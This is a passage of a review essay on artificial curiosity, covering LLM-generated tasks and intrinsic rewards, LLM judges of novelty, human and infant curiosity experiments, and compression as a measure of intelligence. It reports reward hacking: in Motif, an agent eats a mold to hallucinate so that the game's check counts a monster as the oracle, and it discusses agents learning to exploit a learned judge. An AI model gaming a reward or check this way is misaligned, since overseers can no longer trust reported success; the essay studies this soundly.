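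*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) also uses language models to write the worlds. The system keeps an archive of tasks that starts with three descriptions. It picks one at random, looks up similar tasks that the agent has solved or failed, and prompts a language model for a new task that is both learnable and interesting. A language model then writes a Python program for a physics simulator, including the surroundings, the reward and the conditions for ending an attempt. If the program doesn't run, the model gets up to five tries to correct it. The system then has a language model compare the result with the most similar tasks in the archive, and discards it if it isn't interestingly new.

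A simulated robot with six possible actions then trains on the task, starting from what it learned on the most similar task already solved. Separate generated code checks for success. If the robot fails, the system can change the task, for instance by removing obstacles. If the robot still fails after a limited number of attempts, the system archives the task as a failure.

In one run, the robot learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments. The system then combined both features in a single bridge, which the robot also learned to cross. After the robot failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, later tasks with platforms didn't involve pushing. The robot solved 16 tasks in this run and failed six, and the check for interest rejected only one task.

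Faldor and colleagues compared the full system with one that had no archive and one that did not request interesting tasks. The full system produced more varied tasks, as measured by numerical codes for their descriptions and programs. It also scored higher on a count of tasks that were learnable, solved and interesting. Faldor and colleagues call the steady growth of this count a "new high watermark" for the field, but a language model determines which tasks count as interesting. This makes the comparison somewhat circular, because the version without a judge of interest did worse on a measure that relies on a very similar judge. The result on variety is less circular, but it came from runs in which the system treated every task as solvable by the robot.

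The study's 50 human participants judged whether the robot had completed its tasks, not whether the tasks were interesting, so their judgments don't settle this either. They agreed with the generated success checks 72.7% of the time. The disagreements could matter in a long run, because a task wrongly marked as solved becomes a starting point for harder ones.

### Turning suggestions and preferences into rewards

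In both OMNI systems, the language model helps to choose the task, and the agent is rewarded for completing it. Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, made the suggestions themselves the source of an intrinsic reward. Their method, ELLM, describes the agent's situation to a language model in words and asks what to do next. It then compares a description *c* of what the agent did with each suggested goal *g*ᵢ:

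*r* = maxᵢ sim(*c*, *g*ᵢ) if this is above a threshold *T*, and 0 otherwise.

Here sim is the cosine similarity between numerical codes of the two sentences, which is 1 when the codes point in the same direction. Each goal can bring a reward only once per episode. Static on a screen therefore gives at most one reward per episode, and only if the language model generates watching it as a goal.

Du and colleagues tested ELLM in the game Crafter after adding many useless commands, such as "eat zombie". Without a task reward, the agent achieved about six of the game's milestones per episode. Agents with other curiosity rewards, including Random Network Distillation, achieved fewer than three. An agent rewarded for every sensible goal achieved nine. The added commands favoured a method with common sense, but they also made the game more like the real world, where most things an agent could try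 are useless.

About 65% of the suggestions were sensible and possible at that moment. Only 16% lacked common sense, but these made up 32% of the goals for which the agent was rewarded. The suggestions also never included making a wooden pickaxe. Du and colleagues point out that such an omission can permanently keep an agent from learning an important skill. A reward for progress would not rule out the pickaxe, because an agent that made one by accident could detect that it was improving.

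Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, asked for preferences instead of goals. They used NetHack, a difficult dungeon game that describes some events in short messages, such as "The door opens." Llama 2, a language model with 70 billion parameters, read pairs of these messages and chose the one that indicated better play, or neither. A smaller network then learned a score *R* for each message, so that the probability of preferring message *a* to message *b* was

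exp *R*(*a*) / (exp *R*(*a*) + exp *R*(*b*)).

Scores of 2 and 1, for example, mean a 73% chance that the language model prefers the first message. The agent's reward for a message *m* is

*r* = *R*(*m*) / *N*(*m*)ᵝ if *R*(*m*) is above a threshold, and 0 otherwise,

where *N*(*m*) counts how often the message has appeared in the episode and β sets how fast repetition reduces the reward. Without this division, an agent could keep opening and closing the same door.

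An agent trained only on this reward got a higher game score than one trained on the score itself. It killed more monsters and lived longer, while the other agent hurried down to levels it was too weak to survive. An agent trained on both rewards did better still. The intrinsic reward still depended partly on the score, because the messages came from games played by agents being trained to maximise it, and the usual prompt mentioned the score, gold and killing monsters. A prompt without these hints gave worse but still good results.

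In another task, the agent had to find a character called the oracle, deep in the dungeon. With both rewards, it succeeded in about 30% of attempts but almost never went past the first level. It had learned to kill a yellow mold and eat the corpse, which made it hallucinate. If it then stayed near a monster without attacking, the monster sometimes looked like the oracle, and the game's check counted this as success. An agent trained on the task reward alone never discovered the trick, probably because it couldn't survive long enough. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", since each reward produced reasonable behaviour on its own. When they reworded the prompt but kept its meaning much the same, the agent went down the dungeon to look for the real oracle.

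### How well the judgments match people's

Neither system needed very accurate judgments, because avoiding the silliest actions already helps a lot in a game. Mathematics is a harder test. In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) asked 63 people interested in maths and twelve language models to rate how interesting they found the same competition problems and variants of them. Depending on the model, its average ratings explained between 48% and 78% of the variation in people's average ratings. The average ratings from one half of the participants explained 72% of the variation in the other half's, so the best models predicted the typical rating about as well as other people did. But there were only 18 problems, one of them the sum 28 + 13, and a few obvious cases may account for much of the agreement.

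The models were much worse than people at distinguishing interest from difficulty. For a typical participant, ratings of interest and difficulty shared 47% of their variation, while for the reasoning models they shared at least 90%. An agent that relied on such a model would tend to get hard tasks, whether or not they were interesting. More capable models were not always closer to people. Mistral 7B, one of the smallest, reproduced the spread of human ratings better than GPT-5 did.

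Agreement also fell when language models had written the problems. The best correlation with people's ratings was then 0.34, too weak to distinguish from chance in a sample of this size. Models that agreed with people about human-written problems did not do noticeably better than others on machine-written ones. This is a problem for systems like OMNI-EPIC, where almost all the tasks being judged are machine-written. People did not find the machine-written problems dull, however, and rated them about 60 out of 100 on average after Mishra and colleagues had removed the invalid ones.

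The same difficulty arises in automated research. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) reports that systems that generate research ideas often rely on a language model to assess novelty, and cites evidence that such ratings depend on the order of presentation and on signs of authority. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) tested models on 1,381 ideas that experts had rated from 1 to 5. The models often reasoned like the experts but did not reliably give the right score. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) found that six recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, avoided both ends of this scale. This makes a rare, very original idea hard to recognise by its score, though it would do little harm by itself if the models still ranked the ideas correctly.

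*Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning* (2026) reports a more favourable result. On 98 ideas about language processing, its automatic novelty scores differed from the experts' by 1.70 points on average, while the experts differed from each other by 1.73. But the first figure compares the model with a combined expert score, while the second compares individual experts with each other. Combining ratings usually cancels some of their errors, so a judge as good as a single expert should come closer to the combined score than experts come to each other. The model was therefore probably useful but somewhat worse than one expert.

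Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, report a more serious disagreement. They gave language models the background literature of recent computer-science papers and had them write five research questions for each paper. Other models then scored these questions and the paper's own research question. The judges rated the machine-written questions as highly novel and often preferred them to the paper's own, especially when they saw all six together, but experts preferred the questions from the papers.

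The scoring exaggerates the judges' preference because it compares the best of five questions with a single one. If the scores were random, with no ties, one of the five would win five times out of six. This bias doesn't explain why experts who compared the same questions reached the opposite conclusion. The experts mainly complained that many of the generated questions were narrow or stayed too close to one paper, dataset or metric. The judges often missed this fault, but they agreed more with the experts when Sinhahajari and colleagues asked them directly about narrowness.

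### Human interest and the learner's own frontier

Zhang and colleagues defend the use of language models by arguing that people can recognise what is interesting but can't define it, and that every fixed formula has flaws an agent can exploit. For example, an agent rewarded for novelty may produce endless trivial results that differ only superficially. The noisy TV and the encryption device both support this argument.

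Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that OMNI works in practice, but object that its guiding question is in effect "What would a human want to learn next?", which may not be what a machine needs. Ten thousand long multiplications would bore most adults, but a network that hasn't yet found the rule for carrying could learn a great deal from them. The objection holds even if the judge and the learner are the same model, because a language model has no special access to its own "compression frontiers", the regularities it is close to discovering. In their earlier version, they call such a judge an "external social heuristic" and ask for models that can assess their own potential for insight.

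This objection applies to some of the systems more than to others. OMNI measures the learner's progress directly in Crafter and BabyAI, and uses the language model only to remove tasks. But the factor of 0.001 removes them almost completely, so an agent would hardly ever practise a task labelled boring, even one it could learn a great deal from. With a milder factor, such as 0.1, strong progress could outweigh the language model's label, but the agent would spend more time on trivial variants. ELLM doesn't measure what the learner is close to mastering, and the missing pickaxe shows what can go wrong. Gaven and colleagues' MAGELLAN comes closer to what Herrmann and Schmidhuber want, because it predicts success from the learner's own results.

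Their objection is strongest for subjects that people have not explored, where a language model has no human opinions to draw on. None of these experiments tests that case, because people designed Crafter, NetHack and the simulated kitchen around human ideas of what is worth doing.

A learned judge can still be exploited, as the formula could. Zhang and colleagues expect any such model to show flaws once a system optimises against it. If someone trained a task generator to produce tasks the judge would rate as interesting, they write, the judge might eventually stop being a good guide to what is interesting. They suggest correcting it with new human ratings as often as necessary.

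The early systems gave agents little opportunity to learn what the judge overrates. In Crafter, an agent can't change the description of a task, and in NetHack it can only trigger messages that the game's programmers wrote. OMNI-EPIC generates the text that its judge reads, but nobody trained the generator on the judge's verdicts. An agent that writes its own research proposals and is rewarded for their novelty would have a much better chance of learning what the judge overrates. Sinhahajari and colleagues' judges already overrated machine-written questions that nobody had optimised to score well.

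Picking the best of many candidates loses most of its benefit if the judge is weak. Suppose a system generates 1,000 maths problems and keeps the one with the highest rating. If ratings and human interest both follow a bell curve and their correlation is 0.34, the chosen problem will on average be about 1.1 standard deviations more interesting than a typical one. A perfect judge would find one about 3.2 standard deviations above the average. Training the generator on the weak judge's ratings can do worse than this selection, because it can lead the generator to unusual problems that the judge rates highly and people find worthless.

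Some researchers train models to predict results instead of novelty. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) had models predict which of two research ideas would work better on a set of benchmarks. Leading models of early 2025 did no better than chance, while a purpose-built system was right 63.6% of the time. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) collects 11,488 such pairs to train small models for the same task. An idea that works may still be dull, and an agent could learn to exploit this kind of judge too if the judge's forecasts served as a reward. But researchers can check a forecast by running the experiment, whereas to check a rating of interest they must ask people or train the learner and measure what it gains.

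## Studies of curiosity in people and infants

In 2008, Schmidhuber called his own evidence anecdotal and proposed a test in which people rate their reward as they learn, to see whether it peaks when their predictions improve fastest and vanishes when the improvement stops. Several later studies instead recorded which tasks people chose or how long infants looked, and tried to infer what they were seeking.

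### Four families of monsters

Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, analysed the choices of 382 adults in an online game. On each turn, players saw a monster from one of four families, guessed which of two foods it liked, and learned whether they were right. In the easiest family, the monsters differed in one feature, which determined the food. In the second, another feature also varied but didn't affect the food. In the third, the food depended on two features together, and in the fourth it was random. Everyone played 15 turns with each family, then chose a family on each of 250 more turns. Players earned one dollar regardless of how well they guessed.

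Ten and colleagues told 196 of the players to learn as much as they could about all four families and said there would be a test. Of these players, 88 mastered all three learnable families. The other 186 had no goal, but 52 of them still mastered all three.

The players without a goal spent 23.4% of their free turns on the random family, close to the 25% expected by chance. Those who expected a test spent 36.9% of their turns on it, or about 92 turns, more than on any other family. They had a good reason to keep trying, so this may not have been capture by noise. The test would cover all four families, they were doing worst on this one, and the instructions said only that a monster's appearance "might" predict its food.

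To find out what guided the choices, Ten and colleagues gave each family a score at each turn:

score = *w*₁ × share of correct guesses + *w*₂ × learning progress.

The share of correct guesses is calculated over the player's last 15 turns with that family. Learning progress is the absolute difference between the player's results in the first ten and the last nine of those turns. The higher a family's score, the more likely the player is to choose it. Ten and colleagues then found the weights that best fitted each player's choices, leaving out 17 players who had mastered nothing.

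The formula with both terms fitted better than either term alone for more than 70% of the players, but the improvement was small. The average fit scores imply that the full formula gave the family a player chose a probability of about 38%, compared with about 36% for the next-best formula and 25% for random choice.

People also differed in whether learning progress attracted them. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average weight on progress was only 0.08 without a goal and 0.06 with one. The weights varied so much that many players must have had negative weights. Progress therefore helped predict choices partly because some players avoided the families where their results were changing.

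Luck also affects the measure of progress. A player guessing at random will see her results differ by about 14 percentage points, on average, between the two stretches of turns. The difference would be about 20 points if she improved steadily from 50% to 100% over the 15 turns. A player who chose by this measure would therefore find the random family almost as attractive as one she was learning.

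Even so, players whose choices depended mainly on learning progress spent less time on the random family than players who mainly sought out families they got wrong. In the first group, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% in the second. This fits the claim that the drive is useful, but Ten and colleagues grouped the players by the choices they had made. People who learn quickly have more progress to guide their choices, so their ability could explain both their choices and their success.

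In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues let people explore several environments with learnable but noisy sequences of events. People were more likely to stay in an environment when they were making more progress there, and they tended to leave as their progress slowed. This supports a positive answer to Schmidhuber's second question, at least for behaviour. Where people went next depended on how much progress they expected to make and how new the place looked.

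Researchers still disagree about how to define progress. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue that a learner should also be drawn to tasks where its performance is getting worse, and they call for new experiments to test the competing definitions against each other. Schmidhuber's 2008 formula, by contrast, counts forgetting as a loss. Ten and colleagues' measure can't decide between these definitions, because it gives the same value to a player who is improving and one who is getting worse.

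*More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* (2026) reports that the effort people expected to make did not affect their curiosity, which is another difficulty for Schmidhuber's theory. In that theory, interest is the rate of compression progress, so a discovery that takes twice as long should be about half as interesting while it lasts. People may instead be curious about an answer regardless of how long it takes, and consider the effort only when deciding whether to look for it.

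### What infants look at

The psychologist Jean Piaget thought that children first try to fit a new experience into their existing ideas (assimilation) and change those ideas if it doesn't fit (accommodation). Schmidhuber compares assimilation to using a compressor and accommodation to improving it. Infants can't rate their own reward, so researchers measure where the infants look and for how long.

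In *The Goldilocks Effect*, Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012) showed 42 infants aged seven and eight months a box on a screen that opened repeatedly and either contained a toy or was empty. The chance of a toy varied between displays from 0 to 100%. They used a simple statistical model to calculate the surprise of each event, in bits, from counts of earlier events. Infants were most likely to look away when an event was very predictable or very surprising, and least likely at about 1.25 bits, or a probability of 42%.

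The effect was small. An event one standard deviation from the average surprise was about 5% more likely than an average one to make an infant look away. The result barely reached statistical significance, and the analysis did not account for each infant contributing many observations. A second experiment, with 30 infants and three boxes, gave stronger evidence. The increase was 43% when the model took into account which toy had appeared just before.

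Liking moderate surprise is different from liking to learn. If a box contains a toy half the time, each opening carries one bit of surprise, however long the infant watches. An infant who likes about one bit of surprise at a time should keep watching, while one who likes to learn should lose interest once she knows the odds.

An experiment that Poli's team published in 2020 separates the two better. *Individual Differences in Infants' Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity* (De Boer, Poli and colleagues, 2025) describes how it worked. Eight-month-olds saw a shape in the middle of a screen, which then reappeared in one of four places. In each sequence, one place was the most likely, with a probability of 100%, 80% or 60%. Suppose an infant begins by expecting each place equally, and the first appearance raises her estimate for that place from 25% to 40% and lowers the others to 20% each.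 That appearance has two bits of surprise, but its information gain is only about 0.08 bits. Late in a sequence, an appearance in a rare place is still surprising, but it hardly changes her estimates.

Poli's team found that information gain predicted the infants' looking better than surprise or predictability did. Infants looked longer when there was more to learn and tended to look away when there was nothing left to learn. When De Boer and colleagues added more infants, information gain again predicted looking time, but surprise did not. Infants also looked longer when a sequence was less predictable, which the first analysis had not found. Because the larger sample included infants from the first experiment, the second analysis isn't an independent replication.

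These experiments are good evidence that infants distinguish surprise from learning, but weaker evidence that they enjoy learning. An infant may look longer at an informative event simply because she needs more time to take it in. Informative events also tend to come early, as *Eight-Month-Old Infants Meta-Learn by Downweighting Irrelevant Evidence* (2023) notes about its own sequences, and infants may look longer then because everything on the screen is still new. De Boer and colleagues included the trial number in their analysis to account for this.

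De Boer and colleagues also gave 60 of the children an intelligence test at the age of three and a half. Children whose looking had followed information gain most closely tended to score higher, but this relation appeared only in the top third, a group of 20. The linear analysis they had registered in advance found no relation. The result is worth following up, but it is weak evidence that curiosity in infancy makes children more intelligent.

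### Fifty random pictures

Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, built a version of the noisy TV for people. Participants moved through a network of pictures by clicking one of three discs under each picture. Six pictures formed a path to a goal, and two were traps that led back to the start. At the fourth picture on the path, one disc led to a random picture from a set of 50. From there, one disc always led back to the path, and the other two led to another random picture from the set.

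Participants had to reach a goal five times. They knew that there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but the experimenters had made two of them practically impossible to reach, so each participant kept finding the same goal. Of the 57 people in the analysis, 21 found the 2-franc goal, 19 found the 3-franc goal and 17 found the 4-franc goal.

The 2-franc group spent the most time among the random pictures, and their searches did not get shorter from the second round to the fifth. They had some reason to keep searching, since the better goals had to be somewhere. The 4-franc group had already found the best goal, but some kept returning to the random pictures. They were probably not just lost, because 30 of the 57 participants could later draw the whole path from the traps to the last picture before the goal.

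Modirshanechi and colleagues left out four people whom they considered inattentive. Each had taken more than three times their group's average number of steps, and three were in the 4-franc group. But these may have been the people most attracted to the random pictures, in which case the published result understates the attraction.

They then compared agents that sought novelty, surprise or information gain with one that had no intrinsic reward. They defined novelty as −log of the share of earlier steps on which a picture had appeared. After 100 steps, a picture seen once has a novelty of 6.6 bits, while one seen 20 times has 2.3 bits. Each of the 50 pictures stays rare even if a person visits the set often, so an agent that seeks novelty keeps returning. As with any noisy TV, surprise stays at 5.6 bits a jump while information gain fades.

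Novelty explained the choices best, followed by information gain. The novelty-seeking agent predicted more than 40% of people's clicks in the first round and more than 60% in the fifth, compared with 33% for random guessing. However, it had 27 adjustable parameters, and Modirshanechi and colleagues describe it as a summary of the data that may not match how people think. *Novelty is not surprise*, an earlier study by Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2021), also found that novelty drove exploration before people found their first reward, and that surprise made them learn faster.

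This is evidence against the view that people seek only learning, but the simulated agents treated each picture as a bare label, while a person can look at the picture and learn what it shows. Fifty unfamiliar pictures therefore offer a person some compression progress that the measure of information gain doesn't include. That progress should run out once the person knows all the pictures, so it can't easily explain a lasting attraction.

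In the study by Ten and colleagues, players without a goal were not especially drawn to the random family, whose monsters varied in only two features. Perhaps a supply of new things, or the hope of finding something better, attracts people more than unpredictability itself. Modirshanechi and colleagues say that viewing their random pictures was more like changing channels or scrolling through videos on social media than watching a screen of static.

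### Gaze, music and art

Schmidhuber cites a 2005 study by Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi as support for his theory. They measured "Bayesian surprise", which despite its name is information gain, the quantity Storck and colleagues used to reward their agent in 1995. Schmidhuber says it explained certain patterns in people's gaze better than some earlier approaches did.

This supports the idea that people attend to what changes their beliefs. It is weaker evidence about reward, because a driver looks at a car pulling out in front of her whether or not she enjoys learning where it is. It also doesn't test the part of the theory that goes beyond statistics, such as the pleasure of finding the rule behind the digits of π.

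Tests of the theory of beauty have a similar problem. Ten and colleagues cite studies of music and colour combinations among the evidence that people prefer medium complexity, and suggest that a drive for learning progress may explain this preference. But Schmidhuber rejects any fixed ideal level of complexity, so his theory requires the preferred level to change as a person learns.

*Attention Shifts to More Complex Structures With Experience* (2022) reports a change of this kind. The result fits Schmidhuber's theory, but people who wanted a constant amount of surprise would show the same change, because they too would need harder material as they improved.

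A melody in which each note is equally likely to be either of two pitches could distinguish between these explanations. Someone who likes medium surprise could enjoy it indefinitely, while Schmidhuber predicts that a listener will be bored once she knows the odds. A fuller test would estimate each listener's expectations note by note, as the infant studies did with shapes, and check whether her interest follows the improvement in those expectations.

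### From choices to rewards and values

People's choices can rule out some accounts of curiosity, but they can't identify a unique reward, since many rewards lead to the same behaviour. If people sought only surprise, the players without a goal in Ten and colleagues' study should have preferred the random family, and they did not. But a player may return to the third family because she enjoys improving, because she dislikes leaving a task unfinished, or because she thinks the experimenter expects it.

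Ten and colleagues' players reported more interest in the families they had spent more time on, but they gave these ratings after they had finished playing, so some may have inferred their interest from the time they had spent. Ratings during the game would be closer to what Schmidhuber asked for. He also suggested measuring brain activity to see whether reward signals accompany improvements in prediction. Ten and colleagues cite evidence that the brain's reward systems respond to information that people can't use, but most of the studies concerned single facts, such as the answer to a trivia question, rather than gradual improvement at a task.

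Even a perfect measure of the reward would not show what people value. Someone who scrolls through videos until two in the morning has a strong drive to see new ones, but may wish she didn't. Her clicks would look the same if she were glad she had stayed up. Even if people turned out to be most attracted to whatever they were learning fastest, they could still care more about their friends or their work, and think it a mistake to give them up for a steady supply of better puzzles.

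## Whether compression measures intelligence, and whether that makes it valuable

If intelligence is compression, and intelligence is valuable, then compression seems to be valuable too. This argument would show that compression has a value that no study of people's choices could establish.

Hardly anyone denies that compression helps intelligence, since an agent that finds patterns in its surroundings can predict them better and plan accordingly. A stronger claim is that compression tracks intelligence so closely that researchers can use it to measure intelligence. Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI, comes close to the even stronger claim that they are the same thing. In *Marcus Hutter*, a 2020 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he described all of science, though perhaps not all human activity, as an endeavour of compression. He said he saw no difference between compressing, understanding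 and predicting data once scientists have collected them.

### From short programs to good decisions

In the Hutter Prize's FAQ, *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, Hutter argues that better compression allows better prediction, and that an agent needs good predictions to act well. Mazor and colleagues showed that some efficient compressors probably can't be turned into efficient predictors, but Hutter's argument starts from an ideal case with unlimited computation.

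In that case, the best general method is a predictor that Ray Solomonoff described in 1964. It mixes the forecasts of every predictor that a computer program can express. If the program for predictor *q* has ℓ(*q*) bits, its forecast gets the weight 2^(−ℓ(*q*)), so the mixture gives the data *x* the probability

*S*(*x*) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(*q*)) *q*(*x*).

The sum is at least as large as any one of its terms. Taking logarithms, as Delétang and colleagues do, gives

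−log₂ *S*(*x*) ≤ −log₂ *q*(*x*) + ℓ(*q*).

The mixture therefore encodes data of any length using at most ℓ(*q*) more bits than *q* does. If the best predictor for a million observations has a 1,000-bit program, the mixture uses at most 0.001 extra bits per observation on average, even without advance information about which predictor is best. No program can compute the mixture exactly, so real learners can only approximate it.

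An agent also has to choose what to do. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Hutter therefore defined the intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) *V*(μ, π),

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ, *K*(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, and *V*(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect there. Simple environments count most. Compression determines the weights, but the agent's score depends on the reward it earns. Hutter accordingly names both compression and utility maximisation as the key concepts in a definition of intelligence, which is a weaker position than his remark in the interview suggests.

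### A prize for compressing Wikipedia

In 2006, Hutter offered a prize for compressing 100 megabytes of Wikipedia. In 2020, he increased the text to a gigabyte and the fund to €500,000. An entry that beats the record by 2%, for example, earns 2% of the fund. Hutter wanted to encourage work on intelligent programs by replacing the vague concept of intelligence with a file size. He argues that a program has to understand a text to compress it well, just as a reader has to understand it to fill in missing words. In his example, a Wikipedia sentence gives the number of types of something and then lists them, so a reader could restore a missing number by counting the list.

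An entry's size includes its decompressor, so contestants gain nothing by hiding the text inside their program. According to the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll set the record of 110,793,128 bytes in September 2024. This was only 5% below the 2019 baseline, although language models had improved greatly over the same period.

The essay *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* finds that the Hutter Prize has had almost no visible influence on mainstream AI in 20 years, and blames the rule that counts a model's size as part of the compressed size. A model that is a terabyte larger than another and saves 0.01 bits per byte of text needs about 800 terabytes of text to make up for its size, but the contest uses only one gigabyte. The essay proposes that models predict future edits to Wikipedia instead, because they can't have memorised those.

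Hutter has another way to avoid counting a model's weights in the archive's size. An untrained network can predict a piece of text, encode it, train on it and go on to the next piece. The reader's computer can repeat the training while it unpacks the text, so the archive needs to include the training program but not the weights. Hutter reports that large networks have set records for Wikipedia in this way, but too slowly for the contest's limits. The contest's small influence is therefore a reason to change its rules, but not much evidence against the idea behind it.

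### Language models as compressors

Delétang and colleagues tested how well language models compress kinds of data they had hardly trained on. In the paper's table of results, Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained mainly on text, compressed small greyscale pieces of photographs to 48.0% of their size and recorded speech to 21.0%. The abstract gives 43.4% and 16.4%. Both sets of figures are better than the 58.5% for PNG, an image format, and the roughly 30% for FLAC, an audio format. With Chinchilla's parameters included, the compressed files were about 140 times as large as the originals.

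Much smaller networks trained only on Wikipedia roughly doubled the size of the images, so Chinchilla had probably learned to pick up new kinds of pattern as it went along, which is impressive evidence of breadth. But when Delétang and colleagues gave Chinchilla the left half of a photograph and had it generate the rest, its output was incoherent, though less noisy than gzip's. Most people could say roughly what belongs in the missing half, though none could compress the pixels as well as Chinchilla. This difference is hard to explain if compression and understanding are the same thing.

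*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether compression and intelligence are correlated in language models. For 31 models, it compared the bits per character needed to encode recent web pages, computer code and mathematical papers with average scores on 12 tests of knowledge, programming and mathematics. Models that needed fewer bits tended to score higher. The correlation was −0.93, so differences in compression accounted for about 86% of the variation in scores. A straight line predicted the average score to within about three percentage points.

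The models came from many organisations, so the result doesn't depend on comparing large and small versions of one model. But the texts had to match the tests. How well a model compressed computer code was a much poorer guide to its general knowledge. Huang and colleagues left one series of models out of the mathematics analysis because those models had probably been trained on some of the test questions.

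Later work suggests the relation is less simple. Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, found no clear correlation when they repeated the programming comparison with newer models. They then used a wider set of programming tests and gave every model the same brief training in how to format its answers. This time they found a strong correlation (−0.956) between bits per character and the logarithm of the score, not the score itself. On such a curve, if saving 0.1 bits per character raises a score from 20 to 25, saving another 0.1 raises it to about 31. They chose the logarithm after comparing how well different curves fitted, and the curve can't continue past a perfect score, so it may not be a general law. But it suggests that the same saving in bits can raise a good model's score more than a poor model's.

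*Compression Hacking* (2025) reports a correlation between compression and ability of at least 0.83 within each of three model families, but only 0.445 across different designs. Its measure of compression seems to be based on the models' internal representations rather than on code length, so the result doesn't contradict Huang and colleagues. It does show that the correlation can depend on how researchers measure compression.

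All of these studies compare language models, and every model in Huang and colleagues' study was trained to predict text. More computing power and better data improve both compression and test scores, which could explain most of the correlation. A system that compresses better therefore isn't necessarily more intelligent. Huang and colleagues also tested only models that hadn't yet been trained to follow instructions. They note that this training makes a model worse at compressing ordinary text, though people usually find such a model much more useful. The systems most people use today have had a lot of this training, so bits per character may be a poor guide to their abilities.

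### Solving a puzzle by compressing it

A more direct test is to build a system that only compresses and see whether it can reason. In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet published a set of visual puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow a hidden rule, such as moving every object one square to the right, and the solver must fill in the missing half of another pair. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) describes CompressARC, a small neural network that trains only on the puzzle it has to solve.

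The network receives a block of numbers *z* and turns them into all the puzzle's grids, including the missing one. Training minimises

*L* = *D*(*z* ‖ noise) + cross-entropy(known grids).

Here *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the number of bits needed to replace pure noise with useful numbers. The cross-entropy is the number of bits needed to correct the network's mistakes in the puzzle's visible grids. The missing grid adds nothing to *L*, so the network fills it in with whatever results from the shortest description of the other grids.

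In one puzzle, the colour of each box depends on which side of the grid it is on. By the end of training, 14 of the 18 parts of *z* contained no information. The other four stored the positions of the lines between the boxes and a table matching directions to colours. A person would probably describe the rule in much the same way.

CompressARC solved 20% of the public evaluation puzzles after about 20 minutes of training on each puzzle. An ordinary network trained on the same examples solved 0.75%. The work won third place for papers in the annual ARC Prize, according to the competition's technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

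The comparison with the ordinary network doesn't show how much of the gain came from compression, because the networks had different designs. Liao and Gu built a good deal of knowledge into theirs. It treats a puzzle the same way when the puzzle is rotated, reflected or recoloured, and it has a built-in operation for moving things by one square. They used the benchmark's training puzzles to help choose these features.

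The description is also longer than it sounds, because *L* doesn't count the values of the network's 76,000 weights. At two bytes each, these would take 1.2 million bits, while a full grid of 30 by 30 squares in ten colours takes about 3,000. If the weights were counted, as they would be under the Hutter Prize's rules, CompressARC would make every puzzle much larger. The experiment is still good evidence that looking for short descriptions can help a network generalise from very few examples, but it doesn't show that compression is enough without a well-chosen design.

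Systems trained on large amounts of data do far better on these puzzles. OpenAI reported in its September 2026 announcement *GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1.

### Skill, learning and goals

Chollet would not conclude from these scores alone that GPT-6 Astra is more intelligent than CompressARC. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that developers can bring a system to almost any level of skill by giving it enough training data or built-in knowledge. He therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much experience it had. If one student takes a year of lessons and another takes ten to get the same mark in Spanish, the mark measures their Spanish but not their talent for languages. Bits per character and test scores also don't show how much text a model needed to reach its level.

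Hutter's method of compressing while learning partly meets this objection. Suppose two untrained networks each compress a text of 100 million characters, starting at two bits per character and later reaching one. If one network improves after a million characters and the other after 20 million, their codes come to 101 million and 120 million bits. The total code length therefore measures how quickly they learned as well as how well they ended up compressing. It would still favour a network whose designer had built in the right knowledge, as Liao and Gu did, unless the length of the program reflected that knowledge. *Information Capacity* (2025) suggests dividing a model's savings on text by the logarithm of the computation it uses, but this measures how efficiently a trained model runs and leaves out how efficiently it learned.

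Measuring intelligence by compression also leaves out what an agent is trying to do. In the interview, Hutter explains people's taste for patterns by imagining someone who looks at a bush, sees only noise and gets eaten by a tiger. But the leaves contain far more information than the tiger. If an image of the bush takes ten million bits, a slightly better model of the leaves might save 100,000 of them. If one bush in a thousand hides a tiger, learning that this one does provides only about ten bits of information. An agent that cared about code length would study the leaves, but few people would call an agent less intelligent for looking for the tiger because it wanted to live.

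An agent with a perfect model of the world still has to work out what to do. A very short program can encode the rules of chess and predict exactly what position each move leads to. But someone who knows only the rules plays badly, because choosing a good move requires searching through a huge number of possible games. With unlimited computation the search would be trivial, but for any real agent it is a large part of the difficulty. Compression is therefore one component of intelligence, but probably not all of it.

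### From intelligence to value

Even a very strong correlation between compression and intelligence would not be enough to show that compression is valuable. The liquid in a thermometer rises when a room gets warmer, but someone who is cold gains nothing if the liquid rises without the room warming. If compression and intelligence were identical, whatever made one good would also make the other good, but the kind of value they had would still be an open question.

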